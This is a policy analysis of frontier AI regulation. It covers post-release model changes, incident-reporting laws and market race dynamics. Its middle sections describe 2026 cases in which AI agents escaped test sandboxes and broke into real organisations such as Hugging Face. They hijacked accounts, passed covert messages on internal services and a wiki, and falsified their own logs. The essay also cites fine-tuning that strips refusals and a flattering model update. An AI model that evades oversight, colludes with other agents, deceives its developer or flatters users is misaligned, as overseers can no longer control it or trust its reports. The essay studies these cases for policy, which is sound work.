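A regulator that accepts some remaining doubt about a model does so for the version it examined. The developer and some of its customers can change the model the next day.

### How a released model changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The update reached all users by 25 April, and many soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no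 test for flattery and released the update anyway. GPT-4o received several major updates in a year, including this one, so a regulator that had tested it only at launch would have known little about the version in use.

A developer can also change a product without retraining the model, by rewriting its standing instructions or its filters. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok, X blocked the chatbot's account on the social network from editing photographs in that way, but reporters could still make such images in the separate Grok app. A test of one product would have given the wrong answer about the other, and a test of the account from the week before the change would have been out of date. Configuration can matter a great deal, as it does between standard Astra and Daybreak Blue.

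Giving a model new tools changes the consequences of its mistakes. OpenAI built its always-on "dots" agents on Astra 26 days after the model's release, and errors that had been bad advice in a chat window could then become actions in someone's accounts.

Customers can retrain some models on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less, so a customer could damage a safeguard without meaning to.

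If a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of later versions. It can post a corrected model but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, addressed part of this problem when she signed the RAISE Act. Under the agreement quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unrelated company may describe the limits of its knowledge. That is fair to the developer, but the state may receive a report that doesn't explain what happened.

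### Detecting a change from outside

The easiest way to check whether a released model has changed is to send it the same prompts at intervals and compare the answers. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, partly because the later version responded less to a request to reason step by step. The comparison showed that the service had changed, but finding out how took further work, and a change of this kind doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous.

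The number of prompts a tester needs depends on how small a change they want to detect. Suppose Astra's refusal rate on a large set of jailbreaks fell from 91.5% to 86.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 610 prompts before the change and 610 after it. Detecting a fall of one percentage point would take about 12,800 each time. At one cent per answer, each of these larger rounds would cost about $130. But a tester who ran the comparison daily at that significance level would get about 18 false alarms a year, and would have to repeat a test before accusing anyone.

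In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin checked 31 services that sold access to Meta's open Llama models. They found that 11 gave answers with a different statistical pattern from those produced by the weights Meta had published. A regulator checking a closed model wouldn't have published weights to compare against, so it would need to save thousands of answers on the day of its own test. It would still miss changes in subjects that its prompts didn't cover.

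Signed records can preserve proof of what a developer has declared. The developer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the model's file changes, and signs it with a cryptographic key. It can do the same for the standing instructions and filters, and enter each signature in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. This costs very little. Nvidia has signed the models it publishes since March 2025, so customers can check that a download is genuine. For a closed model, a signed record would prove which version the developer declared on a given date, but not that users are getting that version. Developers sell access to dated versions that are meant to stay fixed, but customers have to trust that they do.

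A chip with suitable secure hardware can measure the software loaded onto it and sign the result with a key that its manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. If the measurement matches the signed record of the version a regulator tested, the regulator has good evidence that the same version is running. Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered this for several years, and Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, found that it slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. For a service that costs billions to run, a 7% slowdown would be expensive but hardly prohibitive.

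Apple uses attestation to protect privacy. An iPhone sends a request to Apple's AI servers only if they can prove that they run software listed in a public log. None of the frontier laws requires developers to give regulators a similar proof. The chips that produce these proofs also protect poorly against someone who can open the server. In October 2025 researchers showed in *TEE.fail* that such a person could forge attestations, including those for Nvidia's chips, with less than $1,000 of equipment. A developer that runs its own data centre has that access, so a regulator would also need occasional physical inspections. The proof covers only what the chip measures, so if the filters run on a different machine, that machine needs its own attestation.

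### When a change requires a new assessment

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a risk summary with each new model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Each developer must explain in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. New York's and Illinois's laws take the same approach. The GPT-4o update would probably not have qualified, since flattery has little to do with the catastrophic risks these laws address.

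The EU's code of practice is more demanding. A developer that signed it must redo its risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines its earlier reasons for judging the risks acceptable. Giving a model new tools can count as such a change, as can new training. For its most capable models, the developer must also update its report to the AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions. These updates matter because several small changes, none of them material alone, could together produce a very different product.

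Customers who retrain a model mostly fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Qi and colleagues removed a model's refusals by retraining it on ten examples, which takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. Under the document that China's standards committee issued in 2024, companies should repeat their own security assessment after "important" updates, so someone must decide which updates count as important.

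### What developers must report

If nobody reassesses a model, a regulator may learn of a change only when something goes wrong. The EU and California duties are in force, and the New York and Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
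| What counts | Death or injury after theft of weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
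| Whether the public sees it | No, only a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No duty on the developer to publish it | No duty on the developer to publish it | No duty on the developer to publish it |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York kept its 72-hour deadline through the final negotiations over the law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that California's reports are exempt from public-records requests, but that officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

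A California incident report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York will require the same four things, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance research. Neither state requires companies to report the cause or the repair. The European Commission expects more, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

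Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed California's definition of an incident by limiting some kinds to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that models from four developers had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

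Related incidents began well before the Hugging Face break-in. On 12 May, an OpenAI model in training began leaving messages for other agents on an internal software service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an OpenAI team noticed some of these messages and the agents' unauthorized internet access. Staff handling a related outage in early July did not understand what the messages meant, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had also hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May.

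The main intrusion began around 10 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The next day its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July the company told Hugging Face and the public. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the case from "a company blog post", as 高 reported.

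A short reporting deadline is of little use if the company doesn't recognise what it has seen. OpenAI published within two days of its alarm, faster than any of the state deadlines would have required. But if a 15-day deadline had run from when its staff first saw the unauthorised internet access in late May, it would have expired by mid-June, about a month before the main intrusion.

OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. The groups found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack. Their investigation did not cover what OpenAI's managers knew in May or whether the managers should have stopped the tests then.

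On 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 records of hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything, so a duty on victims to report would not have caught their cases, though it would have caught the Hugging Face case. In its account, Anthropic describes notifying the organisations and Irregular, the company that built the tests, but does not mention notifying a regulator.

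Anthropic's first account was also partly wrong. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In July it had blamed the incidents mainly on a misconfigured test, but by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had ignored strong evidence that their targets were real. These corrections are a good argument for requiring developers to file a short notice within days and a full explanation later. California allows developers to amend their reports but doesn't require them to do so.

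KQED pointed out in its July coverage of the OpenAI case that silence from Google, Meta and others did not mean they had had no incidents. CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) in August, and the Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) in September. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. The UK's AISI reported a case from its own tests on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

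Another OpenAI case did reach the EU's formal channel. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and exchanged about 18,000 posts there over two months. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it, and later filed a report with the Commission. The Next Web calls it the first serious-incident report since the Commission gained its power to fine. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". It is also unclear which deadline applied, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm.

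### Whether models in testing count

California's law covers unreleased models. It defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use. Even so, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

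The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer. METR and Redwood found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which seems close to what the legislature had in mind. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is a little narrower. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which a developer could dispute for much longer than 15 days.

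The EU AI Act's reporting duty may not cover models that are still in development. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the break-in probably falls outside the duty, because the Act exempts research and Article 55 applies to models already on the market. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model whose agents also copied private data from Hugging Face. If the Commission accepted Küsters's reading, it might learn about Sol's smaller part in the break-in but not about the research model's.

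The most demanding tests of an AI model take place before release, often with its safeguards switched off, so a reporting duty that starts at release does not cover some of the most dangerous moments. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones. Küsters thinks the Commission could close the gap through the code of practice or new guidance, without waiting for a new law.

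California has begun to respond. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to an August report (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist (2026), *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents (CBS News (2026), *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). A subpoena can obtain the records from May that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine, but only after the harm has occurred. New York may be able to address its own gap sooner, because its new office can write rules before an incident forces it to (Pozza, Scott and White (2026), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act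 for Frontier AI Models*).

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Other people may notice a problem before the developer reports it, so the AI Office has opened three channels for them. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach, companies that build on a model can complain that its developer has not met its duties, and people who work with a developer can report in confidence. The German wiki case shows why the public channel is useful, because outside researchers found those agents when neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had.

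California also lets the public report incidents confidentially, through the portal described in the Office of Emergency Services' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the office must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public, so even a careful report from an outsider who finds rogue agents could go unread.

Employees see more, and SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. The legislature removed contractors from the retaliation protection late in the process, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how the final amendments narrowed it. Outside companies do a lot of safety testing. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by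 an outside partner, and SB 53 would not have protected an engineer at that partner who noticed the open internet connection.

The employees the law does cover also need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Someone on the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in late May would have had trouble showing either, because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face's servers and the company had no legal duty to report what the agents had done by then.

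## Whether market incentives override security

Every check on an AI model takes time and money. While a company spends another month testing a new model, it earns nothing from it, and customers who choose a rival's product in the meantime may build their software around that product and stay. If a model causes harm after release, outsiders bear much of it, as Hugging Face did in July. A company that cared only about profit would therefore test less than the public would want.

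If market incentives do override security, voluntary testing will get weaker as competition grows, and careful developers will copy careless ones. The counterargument is that markets also punish unsafe products, because customers leave, victims sue and insurers refuse cover.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the argument mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build a transformative AI, and only the first to finish counts. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

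A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It ranges from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, where e is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But if the team would have won anyway, lowering safety only makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so teams choose less safety when there are more rivals or more enmity. If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

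The table uses the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with µ = 2, which means that capability can add up to two points to a score and dropping every precaution adds one.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
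| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals usually make a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

"Racing to the Precipice," by Armstrong and colleagues, reports the surprising result that an AI race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take safety risks to catch up, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. Developers today can read each other's benchmark scores within days of a release, so their situation is closest to the paper's case in which all teams know each other's capabilities. Laws that make companies publish more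 about what their models can do could therefore increase the risk.

More recent work points the other way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper, summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The paper also separates three reasons to race: a developer prefers income sooner, ignores the risk to others, and wants to beat its rivals. Making developers pay for harm would address only the second.

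The Oxford model has a single race with a single winner, while real developers release new AI models every few weeks and share the market. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. Real companies can leave the damage to outsiders, which gives them more reason to cut precautions than the teams in the model have. However, the model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, which could give companies reason to be more careful.

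*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the risk of public exposure. In its model, firms share a market in proportion to their development speed, but a firm that ignores safety may lose its whole share if the public finds out. If such a firm develops 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival, it gets 60% of the market instead of half. Its expected share falls below half once the chance of exposure exceeds one in six.

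In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to take the risk. They did not have to consider lawyers or customers, so the effect may not be the same size in companies.

### A two-firm example

A simpler example shows what a regulator would have to change. Two firms are about to release competing models, and each can either test fully or cut testing short. The numbers represent profit.

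| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **Firm A cuts testing** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Company A does better by cutting its testing whether company B tests fully (6 instead of 5) or cuts too (3 instead of 2). B faces the same choice, so both cut and get 3 each, although both would have preferred the 5 they would get if both tested fully. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how companies might reduce their spending on safety until winning the race was barely worth it.

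Cutting testing gains a firm exactly 1, whatever the other firm does, so both firms do better to test fully if the expected penalty exceeds 1. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If a regulator detects one cut in ten, the fine has to exceed 10, more than either firm can earn. If it detects half of all cuts, a fine just above 2 is enough.

Suppose a company with sales of €20 billion a year has a new model that will raise them by 10%, or about €38 million a week. If it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, only a fine above €385 million would deter it from skipping a week of tests. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is €600 million, which would deter it from skipping up to 11 days. If the AI Office could detect half of all cuts to testing, the same fine would deter a cut of nearly eight weeks. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation,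 with a one-in-ten chance of detection, would outweigh less than half an hour of the new model's extra sales. Hiring more testers to improve detection can therefore deter as much as a large increase in fines.

The firms might also restrain each other, because they compete again at every release. Suppose each firm tests fully until the other cuts testing, then cuts its own testing at every later release. A firm that cuts first gains 1 now and loses 2 at each later release. It does better by testing fully as long as each release is worth at least a third as much to it as the one before. But this works only if each firm can see whether the other has cut testing, which is hard without outside verification.

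All of this assumes that cutting is profitable before any fine. If customers leave a firm after a failure, or a court makes it pay for the damage, the 6 in the table may have to be a 4, and the firm then has no reason to cut.

### Shortened tests and late reports

Google reacted to competition much as the race argument predicts. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google prepared a response. The *New York Times* reported in January 2023 that an internal presentation proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept when releasing AI and described a faster route through its fairness and ethics reviews. This evidence is unusually direct because the plan linked the speed of review to releasing products.

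Accounts of OpenAI's testing rely more on unnamed staff. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers were getting days with a new model, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly through automated tests.

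A shorter test is not always worse, because a computer can now run in an afternoon what took experts weeks in 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated tests on every important release, with slower "deep dives" by experts when the company's safety advisers ask for them. But automation can't explain all of the reduction in testing time, because outside testers such as Apollo Research still need time to investigate unexpected results.

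Anyone can compare dates to see whether a safety report was late or missing, but the reasons for a delay are mostly guesswork. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model three weeks later, although it had promised governments that it would report on significant new models. Google called the first release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. A company might publish late because it rushed the launch, gave the report low priority, or had something to hide.

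Since SB 53 took effect in California, a company that breaks a promise in its safety framework can also break the law, and the disagreement has moved to what the promises mean. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its framework, and so the law, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI answered that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording does leave room for argument, because the framework lists those safeguards for models with "High" hacking ability but explains the danger by referring to models that can also act alone for long periods.

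### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework addresses the situation in the two-firm example. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

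The argument for letting OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker is that refusing criminals adds little protection if they can already get help from the rival's model. This is plausible when the two models are equally capable, and less so when OpenAI's is better. The conditions could also let one developer's weak safeguards justify a large reduction in another's. If a rival's filters stopped half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from stopping 99% to stopping 60% and still meet the condition of being more protective, as long as it also judged that the overall risk had barely changed.

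Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The same revision removed persuasion, such as the mass production of political disinformation, from the risks OpenAI had to test for. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules. The clause shows that OpenAI planned for competitive pressure, but it is not evidence that the company has given in to it. OpenAI must announce any change, so outsiders should be able to tell if it does.

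In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had set out levels of model ability and the safeguards each one required, and the company had promised to pause if it could not provide them, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

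Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest protections, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, might be impossible for one company to achieve. An executive told *TIME* more bluntly that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

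The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls this a "collective action problem". If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise in anticipation of having to choose between keeping it and keeping pace with other developers.

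An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic still promises:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon | Delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All rivals with such models can make that argument for their own | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
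| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has a highly capable model and weak safeguards | No specific commitment, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases |

The race argument is about the situation in the last row. That situation may already matter, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and it said in November that it had met that threshold.

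People who know Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy well disagree about how much version 3 changed it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Both can be right, but a promise with such an escape clause is a much weaker substitute for law.

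Competition was an admitted reason for that revision but is only a suspected reason for some earlier ones. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and it first applied the standard to a model that same month. Anthropic said that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that it relaxed a rule it was not ready to meet. In October 2024 it had also moved its full evaluations from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. That change may well have improved the tests.

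### Scores for the companies

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but did not disclose how would also have scored zero.

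The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, in which a panel of experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades were worst for "existential safety", where no company got more than a D+ and six failed. Grades for the companies' written safety frameworks ranged from B- to F.

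The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The race argument would explain why all four competitors moved in the same direction, but so would a shared conclusion that their early promises were badly designed, which is part of Anthropic's explanation.

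The grades need careful reading. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause, though outside experts awarded the marks. The panel judged companies mostly by what it thinks they should do, while Wang and colleagues judged them by what they had promised. A good grade is also weak evidence of any one product's safety, since the scores "are not certifications of how safely individual models perform", according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

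### Models that companies held back

The best evidence against the race argument comes from 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. It slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

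Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that, besides the two-week training pause, the company had put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many of its experiments with Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to far more of its training and testing, which adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for investigating the Hugging Face break-in alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

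Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said in the same week that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. OpenAI thus accepted a delay that Anthropic did not share, which no company in the two-firm example would do.

There are reasons not to read too much into the pause. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the warning. It had just suffered an embarrassing incident and expected scrutiny from regulators. Its framework also required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and SB 53 made that promise enforceable. The pause may therefore show that a published promise works when it is legally enforceable, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done under market pressure alone.

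The incident does not prove that OpenAI put profit before security. Its monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, and a critic could conclude that the company was trying to save money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports a different explanation from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A company can make that mistake without any commercial motive, though one in less of a hurry might have been more cautious about what it did not know.

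A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's safety staff. The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, as part of streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. In both accounts, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing groups now handle separate subjects such as biology and hacking. An outsider cannot tell from an organisation chart whether this saved money, improved the work or weakened it.

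Staged releases also serve both security and revenue. OpenAI gave only a handful of partners Astra's strongest hacking abilities, which kept them from most criminals. But the company also sees sales of AI for defending computer systems as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026), and a restricted product can be valuable. The safeguards on the general version are harder to explain as marketing, because OpenAI warned that they might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

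A company that holds back a model can lose its lead. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. A race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### Customers, courts, insurers and investors

Business customers press AI companies about security. Banks and hospitals ask who can read their data, and many want a certificate from an outside auditor before they sign a contract. In 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that would let an AI search constant snapshots of a user's screen. Security researchers found that the snapshots were easy to steal. Microsoft withdrew the feature before launch, made it optional and took almost a year to release a safer version.

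However, these customers mainly want to protect themselves. A bank loses money if a model leaks its records, but not if the same model helps a stranger attack a water company. Developers therefore face the most market pressure to prevent harms to the buyer and the least to prevent the catastrophes that frontier laws address.

Consumer demand sometimes works against safety. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which was known for flattering users, with GPT-5. So many users missed the older model that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart in January 2025, and its model's weak safeguards did little to stop its spread.

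Lawsuits can hold companies responsible for some harms that customers ignore. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and alleged that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to beat Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. Within a week of the lawsuit it announced parental controls, though it had already said it was working on better protection for teenagers.

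Liability works less well for disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss, and its owners would have no financial reason to take the other $900 billion into account. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult if the attacker used several models and kept no records.

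Insurance could solve part of this problem, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more. Fire insurers did this for factories in the nineteenth century. So far, many insurers have preferred not to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude these risks from some business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. An exclusion puts pressure on customers, who carry the risk themselves, but it gives the insurer no reason to test the models. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and no such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI.

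Share prices fall after failures but can recover quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that its checks had missed, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company lost roughly a third of its market value within weeks, but it kept about 97% of its subscription business and its shares recovered within months. Customers who had built their systems around CrowdStrike found it easier to keep using it than to replace it. The same may be true of companies whose software depends on one developer's models. This is only one case, and CrowdStrike did tighten its testing afterwards.

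### Companies that ask for rules

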